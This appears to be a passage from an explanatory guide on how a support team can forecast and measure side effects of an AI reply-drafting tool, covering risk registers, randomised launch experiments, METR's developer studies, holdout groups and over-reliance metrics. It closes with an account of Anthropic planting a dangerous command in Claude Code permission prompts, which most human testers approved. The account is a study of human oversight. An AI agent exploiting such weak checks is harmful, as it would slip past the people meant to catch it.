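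The risks the assistant listed were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do, while people listed more of the systemic and long-term risks. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1, and current models may do better. A participant also noticed that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short, which is a form of over-reliance. The group should therefore finish its own list before asking a model what is missing.

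### What people miss

When forecasting a feature's effects, developers tend to start with faulty output. Before they had any help, most of Wang and colleagues' participants began with ways the feature could fail, such as a wrong summary. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared the risks developers mention in their model documentation with a public database of AI incidents.

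| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 2% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |

Model documentation differs from a forecasting session, and the people who write it may not know which product will use the model. The 2% is probably also too low, because slow harms such as dependency rarely produce an event that anyone reports, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. The figures for malicious use are a good reason to spend time considering what people will learn to exploit.

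Many people never forecast second-order effects properly. *That's important, but* (Do and Jiang, 2023) reports interviews with 20 computer-science researchers, who generally thought that considering unintended consequences was important but rarely did it. At a company observed in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025), one team filled in its assessment templates afterwards, just to show clients that it had complied.

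Nahar and colleagues then gave 29 practitioners short, surprising stories about their own systems. In one example, software that schedules lift repairs learns that hardly anyone uses the accessible lift and keeps postponing its maintenance, until the lift traps the one employee who depends on it. People who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as people who read ordinary ones, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This shows that they took the task more seriously, but not that the harms were likely. The support team could open its session with a story in which the tool goes down and nobody on the late shift knows how to work out a refund.

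### Whether forecasts come true

Company filings provide the closest thing to a test of real forecasts. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka et al., 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had described to American investors. In 45% of cases the company had disclosed that type of risk before the incident, and in half it never disclosed it. The filings covered 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media.

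Investor filings are a poor guide to what a product team could foresee, because companies only have to disclose risks that matter to investors and may leave out other harms they foresaw. The criteria for a match were also loose, since a general sentence about the company's AI could qualify. Because the study starts from incidents, it can't show how many predicted harms never happened.

None of these studies tracked a product team's forecasts to see which came true. Experts can get the direction of an effect wrong, as most of the researchers in Conlon and Schwardmann's study of AI advice did, and as others did about programmers' speed (see the section on the launch experiment). A team should treat its forecasts as reasons to check for an effect, and write them so that it can easily find out if they were wrong.

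### The register

A register lists each forecast with its mechanism, earliest noticeable sign, measure, threshold and owner. The following four rows are invented examples for the support tool. Later sections explain the measures.

| Effect | Mechanism | Earliest visible sign | Measure | Threshold and action | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Drafts are usually right, so agents stop checking refund amounts | Agents send billing drafts within seconds | Share of sent drafts that are wrong | Above 3%: leave the amount blank for agents to fill in | Head of support |
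| Lost skill | New agents edit drafts and never learn the refund rules | New agents can't answer billing tickets when the tool is down | Score on test tickets without the tool | 10 points below the pre-launch score: one morning a week without drafts | Training manager |
| Displaced behaviour | The draft already has an answer, so agents stop reporting product faults | The engineers' fault channel goes quiet | Fault reports per 1,000 tickets | Down by a quarter: add a "report a fault" button to each draft | Product manager |
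| Feedback loop | The tool learns from replies that it largely drafted | Replies to different customers use the same phrases | Share of training replies written without a draft | Below 30%: pause retraining | Lead engineer |

The mechanism column is worth filling in because it shows what would prove the forecast wrong. For example, if fault reports fall because the product has fewer faults, the button in the third row is unnecessary. Each person can also write down the chance that a row will cross its threshold by day 100. Comparing those guesses with the results would give the team a record of how good its forecasts are, which the published research lacks.

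### Deciding what to watch first

People barely agree when they score effects for severity and likelihood. Wang and colleagues had three people, all experienced in responsible AI, rate each harm. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, they reached 0.09 for severity and 0.14 for likelihood. If a team multiplies such scores and sorts by the result, the ranking is mostly noise. Three rough levels for severity, with a discussion wherever people differ by two levels, would avoid implying precision that the scores don't have.

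Before launch, whether a harm can be reversed should usually count for more than how severe it is. A wrong refund is annoying, but the company can correct it in 54 minutes. But if the engineers don't label replies that began as AI drafts, they may never be able to separate them from replies that people wrote alone. Adding the label before launch is a small job, so it should come first even though the harm seems remote.

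How quickly an effect appears determines how the team will detect it. An effect that appears within two weeks will probably show up in the launch experiment, so it needs little more than a guardrail metric. Lost skill may take a year to appear and months of training to repair, so it needs a baseline measurement before launch and a scheduled date for the owner to measure it again.

One objection is that the list never ends, since eight groups, five questions and three dates already make 120 prompts, and every answer has consequences of its own. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) describes a related dispute, in which critics object to assessing specific consequences while a technology is at an early stage, and others reply that ethical assessment has to come before a technology in order to shape it. The critics are right about the outer ring of a futures wheel, but their case is weaker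 for a feature that is weeks from launch, because the team knows who will use it and can watch them in a pilot.

The register can be useful without being complete. An effect gets a row only if the team would act on it before launch or could notice a sign of it afterwards. Other effects go on a plain list that the owners reread at each review. To find effects that nobody predicted, the head of support can ask a few agents every month what they do differently now, and add a row when an answer surprises her.

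## Running the launch experiment

Support agents can describe what they do differently since the drafting tool arrived, but the company needs a comparison group to estimate how their tickets would have gone without it. If the company assigns the tool at random, the two groups differ at the start only by chance, and a later difference too large to be explained by chance probably comes from the tool. Comparing agents who chose to use the drafts with agents who didn't gives much weaker evidence, because those who chose to may already have been faster.

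### What to randomise

The invented company could randomise tickets, agents or whole teams.

If the company randomises by ticket, the system randomly shows or hides a draft for each incoming message. Every agent then works with and without drafts in the same week, so differences in skill between agents largely cancel out and the company gets an answer quickly. The drawback is that agents carry what they learn from one ticket to the next. An agent who learns a refund rule from a draft can apply it to a later ticket without one, which makes the tool look less useful than it is. But if months of using drafts have made agents worse at writing replies alone, their tickets without drafts suffer and the tool looks more useful than it is. Randomising by ticket therefore suits questions that can be answered quickly, such as which of two versions writes better drafts.

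Randomising by agent gives habits time to form, because each person either has the tool throughout the experiment or doesn't have it at all. But agents can still affect each other. Those without the tool may copy good replies from colleagues who have it. The two groups may also share a queue. If agents with drafts finish sooner and take the next easy ticket, the others are left with the hard ones and their solved rate falls, which makes the tool look more effective than it is. The company can prevent this by having the system assign tickets to both groups at random.

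*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen customer-service agents. Copying was probably less of a risk there because the agents worked independently and 84% worked entirely from home.

Randomising whole teams prevents most copying, since people mainly copy from those they work with. *Primer for clinical researchers on innovative trial designs for emergency medicine* recommends randomising groups when people in different arms of a trial might share information, but warns that there may be too few groups and that some may refuse to go without the treatment. A stepped-wedge design avoids the refusals by giving every team the tool eventually, in random order. However, by the end there is no team without the tool to compare with, so the design can't detect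 an effect that takes longer to appear than the rollout.

The hypothetical company should randomise individual agents rather than teams. Most of the side effects in its register are individual habits, and it has too few teams to randomise by team, as the calculations below show.

### Access and use

Alibaba's assistant diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution, and customer service agents could use, change or ignore what it wrote. Agents with access finished chats faster and got better ratings from customers. But their customers were about as likely as other agents' customers to return with the same problem within three days, which a team measuring only speed and ratings would have missed.

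The average also obscured worse results among the fifth of agents who had the best ratings beforehand. Their ratings fell and their repeat contacts rose. These agents handled several chats at once, and when they used the assistant in one, they spent longer away from that chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted a routine that already worked well. The invented company might reasonably let its best agents turn the drafts off.

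Because agents can ignore a tool, an experiment can measure two effects. The effect of access is the difference in outcomes between everyone who was offered the tool, including people who never opened it, and everyone who wasn't. The effect of use is the difference the tool makes to the work where people used it. Suppose access raises the invented company's solved rate from 70% to 71%, and agents use drafts on half of their tickets. If the drafts make no difference to the other half, their effect on the tickets where agents used them is 1/0.5, or 2 percentage points.

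That condition may fail here, because an agent can learn from a draft and then write her own reply. The effect of access doesn't depend on that condition. It is also the effect the company needs to know for its decision, because the company controls only whether to offer the tool.

### Fixing or logging the model version

In most A/B tests, the company controls both versions of the product, but the supplier of an AI feature's model may change it halfway through the test. *AgentAssay* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an AI system sends 93% of support tickets to the right place on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after an unannounced model update that the team discovers through customer complaints. In a launch experiment, such an update would affect only the agents with the tool, and their final average would mix results from the old and new models, so it would not describe either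 one.

A model update can change users' behaviour too. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) analysed about 140,000 chatbot sessions from 7,955 users. People quickly settled into fixed ways of wording requests, but those who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 started experimenting again. If agents do the same, an update in week six would leave the team unable to tell settled habits from newly forming ones.

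The team should therefore ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and keep its own instructions and settings fixed too. Settings can matter as much as the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's developers stopped ignored code suggestions from reappearing, which cut the number of dismissed suggestions by 22% without any change to the model.

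If the supplier can't guarantee a fixed version, the team should log every draft with the version, instructions and settings used to produce it. The team can't count on recreating a draft later, because the model may answer the same ticket differently. The log also won't show changes that the supplier doesn't announce, so the team can run the same 200 old tickets through the tool every week and have someone mark the drafts. With 200 tickets, the team would easily detect a fall from 93% to 71%, but not a fall of two points.

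Freezing the model means the team goes without improvements when better models appear every few months. A sensible compromise is to accept an update during the experiment only if it fixes a serious fault, and then to analyse the periods before and after it separately. After the experiment, the team can test a promising new model against the old one by randomising tickets between them.

### How many tickets the experiment needs

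The invented company has promised to switch the drafts off if the solved rate falls from 70% to 68%, so its experiment must be able to detect a drop of two percentage points. A common rule of thumb for the number of observations in each group is

*n* = 16 × variance / (difference)².

The 16 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. For a yes-or-no result such as "solved", the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The company therefore needs

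*n* = 16 × 0.21 / 0.02² = 8,400 tickets in each group.

Randomising by ticket would provide the required 16,800 tickets, 8,400 in each group, in under two weeks. Detecting a drop of one point instead of two would take four times as many, 33,600 in each group, because halving the difference quadruples the sample needed.

Randomising agents makes the calculation harder, because tickets handled by the same agent are not independent. A good agent solves a larger share of her tickets, so the company learns less from her 500th ticket than from the first ticket of another agent. The intra-cluster correlation, *ρ*, measures how alike one agent's tickets are. The invented company's value is 0.01. Even this small value means that agents' true solved rates have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points, so roughly two-thirds of agents are between 65% and 75%.

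If each group has *k* agents with *m* tickets each, the *km* tickets are worth only

effective sample = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 100 agents in each group, the effective sample reaches 8,400 when each agent has handled about 520 tickets. Agents handle 50 a week, so the experiment takes a little over 10 weeks instead of two.

| Length of experiment (invented figures) | Tickets per group | Effective sample per group | Smallest drop it can reliably detect |
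|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 5,000 | 3,360 | 3.2 points |
| 4 weeks | 20,000 | 6,690 | 2.2 points |
| 10 weeks | 50,000 | 8,350 | 2.0 points |
| 26 weeks | 130,000 | 9,290 | 1.9 points |
| No limit | No limit | 10,000 | 1.8 points |

As *m* grows, the effective sample approaches *k*/*ρ*, which is 100/0.01 = 10,000, so it can never reach the 33,600 needed to detect a one-point drop, however long the experiment runs. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check for this: the number of clusters in each group must exceed *ρ* times the sample that independent observations would need. The company's 100 agents are enough for a two-point drop, which requires more than 84, but not for a one-point drop, which requires more than 336.

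The same ceiling limits what the company can learn about its best agents. The top fifth would be about 20 people in each group, with an effective sample of at most 2,000, so the company could easily miss a drop of less than four points. Randomising teams would be no better, because if the 200 agents work in 20 teams, with 10 teams in each group, and tickets within a team have a correlation of 0.005, the ceiling is again 10/0.005, or 2,000.

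These results depend heavily on *ρ*. If it were 0.02, the ceiling would be 5,000 and the company couldn't reliably detect even a two-point drop. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives typical values of 0.01 to 0.10 for education research at hospitals and teaching programmes, so 0.01 may be optimistic. Hemming and colleagues describe a planned trial of breastfeeding support with 20 teams of midwives in each group. To detect a rise from 40% to 50%, 22 mothers per team would have been enough at a correlation of 0.005, but no number would have been enough at 0.07. A company can estimate its own *ρ* from last year's tickets before it commits to a design.

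**Adjusting for pre-launch data** can shorten the wait by using what the company knew about each agent before the launch to remove differences unrelated to the tool. *Variance reduction combining pre-experiment and in-experiment data* (2024) describes the standard method, known as CUPED, as a linear regression on data from before the experiment. If agents' earlier solved rates explain half of the variance between them, the experiment needs only about 143 tickets per agent to detect a two-point drop, which takes three weeks instead of ten. It still couldn't detect a one-point drop.

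The team must also decide in advance how to read an unclear result. In the GitHub Copilot experiments, which mostly ran for one or two weeks, Microsoft's developers chose their target metrics beforehand. They also delayed a release if the results were too uncertain to rule out harm, even when no guardrail metric had got significantly worse. The support team needs the same rule. In the first week, the gap between its two groups will typically vary by about 1.1 points through chance alone, so a two-point gap would be weak evidence of harm and no gap at all would be weak evidence of safety. (Checking every day and stopping at the first bad figure creates more false alarms, which the section on monitoring covers.)

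### METR's first experiment

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two experiments on programmers. For the first, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects were mature and averaged more than a million lines of code.

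The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each one. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, recorded their screens, and reported their working time. METR paid them $150 an hour. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

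Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts also predicted a reduction, with economists estimating 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

The tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. But the coin flips had by chance put slightly harder tasks in that group, so the researchers corrected for this using the developers' estimates of how long each task would take without AI. These estimates predicted the actual times fairly well, so the developers understood their work well and were wrong mainly about the tool's effect on how long it took.

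Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, and they already knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were large and complex, the AI didn't have the unwritten knowledge needed to work on them, and its output was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings.

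The study was small, its participants were unusually experienced, and the tools they used are now far out of date. Its finding that people's sense of how long the work took differed from the measured time is still useful. A launch survey in which agents report that the drafts save them time would not be enough to show that they do.

### METR's second experiment

METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first study. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) mainly explains why the results are unreliable.

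| Developers | Estimated change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer estimates suggest that AI now saves time, but both intervals include zero. The larger problem is that some developers and tasks were missing from the experiment. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

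The missing people and tasks were probably the ones AI helped most, so METR thinks the real time saving was larger than its estimates. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to accept the restriction. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so they could no longer say how long a task had taken.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) reanalysed the data and found a time saving of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour. The estimate rose to roughly 20% when TFD assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the most favourable cases in the data. These assumptions were deliberately generous, and a reanalysis cannot recover tasks that nobody submitted.

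In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first study recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A year later, this had become common enough to spoil the follow-up experiment.

People may refuse to work without a tool because they have lost a skill, or simply because the tool is good. Either way, the experiment loses its control group. A company can order its staff to work without the drafts, but they may paste tickets into a private chatbot instead, so the control group would still be using AI. The best time to set up a control group is before launch, when staff don't yet have the tool.

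Once that moment has passed, teams are left with self-reports like those in METR's May 2026 survey. The median respondent estimated a threefold change in their working speed (METR, 2026). METR's own staff, who knew about the first experiment, gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had raised the value of their work.

In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave everyone the same programming task and randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had AI and nobody could choose the task, which avoids both of the earlier problems. But such an experiment shows only how much better one model is than another. To learn whether it should have the feature at all, a company still needs a comparison group without it.

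### Novelty effects and holdout groups

A novelty effect is a change in use that comes from the feature being new and fades as users get used to it. In the first week, support agents may open every draft out of curiosity. Users can also dislike a change at first and come to like it later, as iGoogle's users did with a redesign.

If agents open a smaller share of their drafts over time, the novelty may be wearing off, the drafts may have got worse, or the tickets may have got harder. The invented company can separate these explanations by staggering the launch, giving the tool to 50 randomly chosen agents from the control group after the ten-week experiment. Suppose that in week 11 these new users open 80% of their drafts, while the agents who have had the tool since week 1 open 55%. Both groups are working on the same kinds of ticket with the same model, so the difference must come mostly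 from experience with the tool.

The other 50 agents become a holdout group and continue to work without the tool for a year or more. This group can reveal effects that take longer than ten weeks to appear. It also lets the company apply its switch-off rule, because the rule's exception depends on how agents without drafts are doing.

A holdout costs money because its agents lose the time the tool would save them. With drafts on simple tickets only, the tool saves 510 hours a week across 200 agents, or about two and a half hours each. Holding back 50 agents gives up about 128 hours a week. Holding back 20 would give up only 51, but after six months the smaller group could reliably detect only changes of about three points or more, compared with 2.2 points for the larger group. Holding back 50 is worth the lost hours in the first year, when the company knows least about the tool's effects.

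The holdout also needs some care to remain a fair comparison:

- Managers shouldn't hold its members to speed targets set for people with drafts.
- New employees should enter it at random, or the group will shrink as people leave and end up with only experienced agents.
- If someone in the holdout gets hold of the tool anyway, the analysis should still count them in the holdout. Moving them would remove the keenest people from one side only, and the two groups would no longer be comparable.

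### What usage logs can show

A company without a holdout may try to trace slow changes in its usage logs, which are easy to misread, as *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) shows. The study used two samples of conversations with Microsoft's chatbot Bing Copilot from April to September 2024. One contained about 1,000 random conversations from each day. The other contained every conversation that 11,905 users had in that period. To find people who were probably new, the researchers left out anyone who had used the chatbot in the previous three months.

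The daily samples suggested that people were learning fast. Users' messages became about one and a half times as complex, measured by sentence length. Simple factual questions fell from 62% of conversations to 49%, while requests to write something rose from 6% to 12%.

Yet individual users hardly changed. Their messages became 6% to 10% more complex, and the share of conversations in which the chatbot completed the task rose by 0% to 2%. By the end, they were using the chatbot for 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and topic. Most of the overall change came from new users, who already behaved differently from earlier users when they joined. Heavy users also differed from light users from the start, so frequent use didn't cause those differences.

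The same thing could happen in the invented support team. Suppose 50 agents use the tool in January and edit 60% of their drafts. By June, another 50 agents have joined, and they edit 20% of theirs. The dashboard shows editing down from 60% to 40%, and a manager concludes that agents have grown careless, although no agent's behaviour has changed. Following the same people over time and plotting their behaviour by weeks since they started would prevent this mistake.

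The measure of completed tasks is weak. A language model labelled the conversations, and two people who labelled a sample by hand agreed on only 62% of cases. Hicke and Tomlinson treat the measure mainly as a sign of whether the user had a concrete task. Averages can also hide opposite changes in different people, and the data come from one chatbot in 2024.

The study measured what people asked for, so it also doesn't show that slow side effects are rare. Someone can ask the same kind of question for six months while checking the answers less and less. The study does suggest that a team shouldn't count on users to discover better ways of working by themselves. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that people settle early into a way of wording requests, so training in the first week may achieve more than the same training in the third month.

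### Predicting slow effects from fast measures

A team that can't wait a year may try to predict the long-term effect from short-term measures, which statisticians call surrogates. First, it uses past data to learn how the short-term measures relate to the long-term outcome. Then it applies that relationship to the short-term changes in its experiment.

Suppose the invented company looks back at its old reply templates. Each extra point on the solved rate in week four went with 0.8 points after a year, and each minute saved on editing went with another 0.5. In the launch experiment, the tool raises the solved rate by 0.5 points and saves 2 minutes of editing. The predicted effect after a year is

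0.8 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.4 points.

This prediction requires random assignment in the experiment. It also assumes that the feature affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and that the relationship between those measures and the outcome is the same for the new feature as it was in the past data.

An AI feature can easily violate both assumptions. If agents slowly forget the refund rules, the solved rate may fall in month nine without any sign in week four, so part of the effect bypasses the surrogates. The second assumption fails if minutes are now saved for a different reason. Agents edited less with the old templates because the text was better, but they may edit less with the drafts because they have stopped reading. If all of the saved time came from skipped checks, the second term would no longer count in the tool's favour, and at most 0.4 points of the predicted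 benefit would remain.

Adding more short-term measures helps only if they capture what is going wrong. The weekly audit of sent drafts would be a better surrogate than editing time, because it records errors directly. After a year, results from the holdout group would show how accurate the prediction was and whether the company can rely on it for the next feature.

### Taking the feature away

In a withdrawal experiment, a company removes a feature from randomly chosen people who are used to it. The section on displaced behaviour describes a similar experiment, in which researchers asked people to give up ChatGPT for a while. A withdrawal experiment is most informative when the company also has a holdout. Suppose the invented company takes the tool away from 50 agents for four weeks after a year.

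| Group (invented figures) | Solved rate |
|---|---|
| Still have the tool | 71% |
| Never had the tool | 70% |
| Had the tool and lost it | 66% |

Compared with people who never had the tool, the gain is one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance with groups of this size. The gap between the first and last rows is five points, but the other four are what agents lose when the company takes away a tool they have got used to. If the company had run only a withdrawal experiment, it would have counted that loss as a benefit of the tool.

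The four-point gap could mean that agents have lost skill, or only that the change disrupted their work. If their solved rate recovers by the fourth week, disruption is the more likely explanation. If it stays at 66%, the company should test which tasks they can no longer do.

Withdrawing the tool also hurts customers. The 50 agents handle 10,000 tickets during the four weeks, so if their solved rate is 66% instead of 71%, about 500 more customers have to write again. The company should avoid its busiest season, warn the agents, reduce their workload, and agree beforehand on how low the solved rate can fall before they get the tool back. It should also ask them, without threatening punishment, whether they used another chatbot during the four weeks.

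## Measuring over-reliance

A launch experiment can show that a drafting tool helps support agents solve more customers' problems, but not whether the agents still notice when a draft is wrong. To find that out, the company has to know what the agent would have answered alone, what the tool answered, and which answer was right. An ordinary usage log contains only the tool's draft and the agent's final reply.

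Researchers use a two-step test to find out what a person would have answered without AI. The person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, 20 of which used a test of this kind. The test measures behaviour while the tool is present. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) distinguishes this from how well people judge later without the tool (see the section on loss of skill).

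### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Suppose the invented company gives its agents 200 closed tickets and asks them to decide whether each customer is entitled to a refund. Experienced staff have already settled the right answers.

| Who was right at first (invented figures) | Tickets | What the agents did next |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and tool | 110 | Kept the right answer |
| Only the tool | 60 | Switched to the right answer on 45, kept the wrong one on 15 |
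| Only the agent | 20 | Kept the right answer on 8, switched to the wrong one on 12 |
| Neither | 10 | Kept the wrong answer |

The weakest measure is agreement, the share of final answers that match the tool's. Here it is 177 out of 200, or 88.5%. But on 120 tickets the agents had given the same answer before they saw the tool's, so most of this agreement isn't reliance.

The switching rate is a better measure because it counts only the tickets on which the agent and the tool disagreed at first. Agents adopted the tool's answer on 57 of those 80 tickets, or 71%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses both measures and excludes cases without initial disagreement when assessing whether reliance was appropriate. The switching rate still doesn't separate the 45 good switches from the 12 bad ones.

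For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |AI's answer − first answer|.

If an agent first proposes a $40 refund, the tool suggests $60 and the agent settles on $55, the weight is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review inverts this fraction.) Unlike a count of switches, the measure captures partial influence, but neither shows whether the advice was right. In this example, a weight of 0.75 is good if the customer was owed $60 and bad if the customer was owed $40.

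### Separating good switches from bad ones

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this with a pair of numbers:

- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched, out of those where the person was wrong and the AI right. In the example it is 45/60, or 0.75.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right and the AI wrong. In the example it is 8/20, or 0.40.

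A perfect score is 1 on both measures. The agents under-relied on the tool in 15 tickets, where they rejected a correction they needed, and over-relied on it in 12, where they gave up a right answer for the tool's wrong one. Schemmer and colleagues leave out tickets where the agent's first answer matched the tool's, because nobody can tell whether the tool influenced the agent.

An "over-reliance rate" can vary widely depending on how it is calculated. The agents gave up a right answer in 12 of the 20 cases where they could have, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis would divide the same 12 by all 80 disagreements, which gives 15%. An older approach, used in ten of the studies they reviewed, counts every wrong AI answer that matches the person's final answer, which gives 22 out of 30, or 73%. A team that quotes a rate should therefore say what it divided by.

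The two measures also show whether people can tell good advice from bad. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which applies them to advice from language models, divides the rate at which people follow right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. People who couldn't tell the difference would score 1, and the support agents score 0.75/0.60, or 1.25. With only 20 tickets in the smaller group, this gap could be due to chance. To estimate relative self-reliance to within ten percentage points, the company would need about 92 such tickets, which would take a test of roughly 920 tickets in all.

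Experiments on explanations show why a team needs both numbers. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and showed half of them which words had influenced the AI. The explanations raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a barely statistically significant increase, and left relative self-reliance about the same (72% without them, 69% with them). The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, so these rates don't predict what people would do with a good tool.

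Other explanations reduced one mistake but increased the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples made people more willing to adopt right advice but less able to resist wrong advice. In *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, 126 people classified images, and some of them saw explanations alongside the AI's confidence scores. This had the opposite effect. A score that combined both mistakes could have stayed the same in either experiment.

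A combined score can also improve while people get no better at catching errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. But people overrode wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could easily be chance.

### How better accuracy can hide over-reliance

On the 200 tickets, the agents alone were right 65% of the time and the tool alone 85%. Together they were right on 163 tickets, or 81.5%. The tool corrected 45 of the agents' mistakes and introduced 12 new ones, a net gain of 33 correct answers. A manager who saw only the rise from 65% to 81.5% would miss that the agents had abandoned 12 of the 20 right answers that the tool disputed.

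Now suppose the company trains agents to trust the tool more. Afterwards they switch to the tool's answer on 57 of the 60 tickets where only the tool is right, but keep their own answer on just 2 of the 20 where only they are right. Accuracy rises again, to 84.5%, while the number of over-reliance errors rises from 12 to 18. Agents who accepted every answer without reading it would reach 85%, so rewarding accuracy alone would encourage them to do that.

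Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. If all errors do equal harm, agents who accept everything serve customers better than agents who use their own poor judgement. But if an error the tool introduces does more than 3.75 times as much harm as one it prevents (45/12), the company would have been better off without the tool. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an AI led someone to give up a right answer or the person would have been wrong anyway.

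### What a good decision-maker could achieve

If accepting every AI answer gives 85%, a team might ask how much its agents could add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show how to calculate this in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. Their baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher, which here is 85%. Their benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and chooses between them.

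The benchmark depends on what the case reveals. Suppose the only useful clue is whether the customer is returning a faulty product.

| Tickets on which agent and tool disagreed (invented figures) | Tool right | Agent right |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary returns | 48 | 2 |
| Faulty products | 12 | 18 |

The best policy is to follow the tool on ordinary returns and the agent on faulty products. It gets 110 + 48 + 18 = 176 tickets right, or 88%. Good judgement can therefore add three percentage points to the baseline, and the agents scored 6.5 points below the benchmark.

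Guo and colleagues divide this shortfall in two. Imagine someone who takes the tool's answer as often as the agents did, on 57 of the 80 disagreements, but picks the best tickets to do it on. This person would follow the tool on all 50 ordinary returns and on 7 of the faulty products, and would score about 87.3%. The remaining 0.7 points up to the benchmark are the reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often. The 5.8 points between 87.3% and the agents' 81.5% are the discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong tickets. (Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the three points that good judgement could add, which gives 0.23 and 1.93.)

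So the agents over-rely on the tool by this definition, since the best policy follows it on only 50 of the 80 tickets. They need to know that the tool is weak on faulty products. Just telling them to trust it less would hardly help.

Whether the agents are over-relying on the tool can depend on the benchmark. If the tickets contained enough information to identify every wrong answer, the ideal decision-maker would follow the tool on 60 of the 80 tickets, so the same agents would be under-relying slightly. Nobody knows exactly how much a careful person could learn from a real ticket, so Guo and colleagues calculate both an upper and a lower estimate of the benchmark.

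Guo and colleagues also applied the method to earlier experiments. In one, people answered multiple-choice questions from an American law-school admission test, and the original researchers suspected that explanations hadn't helped because people relied on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but found that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from people misjudging which questions to accept its answers on. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from their answers. A team whose tool is that much better than its staff should ask whether a human check is worth having, or whether the staff need more information to do it.

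### Measuring reliance in a live product

Agents who work through 200 old tickets know they are taking a test and no customer is waiting. The most direct way to measure over-reliance in a live product is to plant an error and see whether anyone catches it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of this kind. Claude Code, an AI tool that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer, can ask for permission before each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Nothing dangerous could run, because the researchers had changed only the text on the screen. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured.

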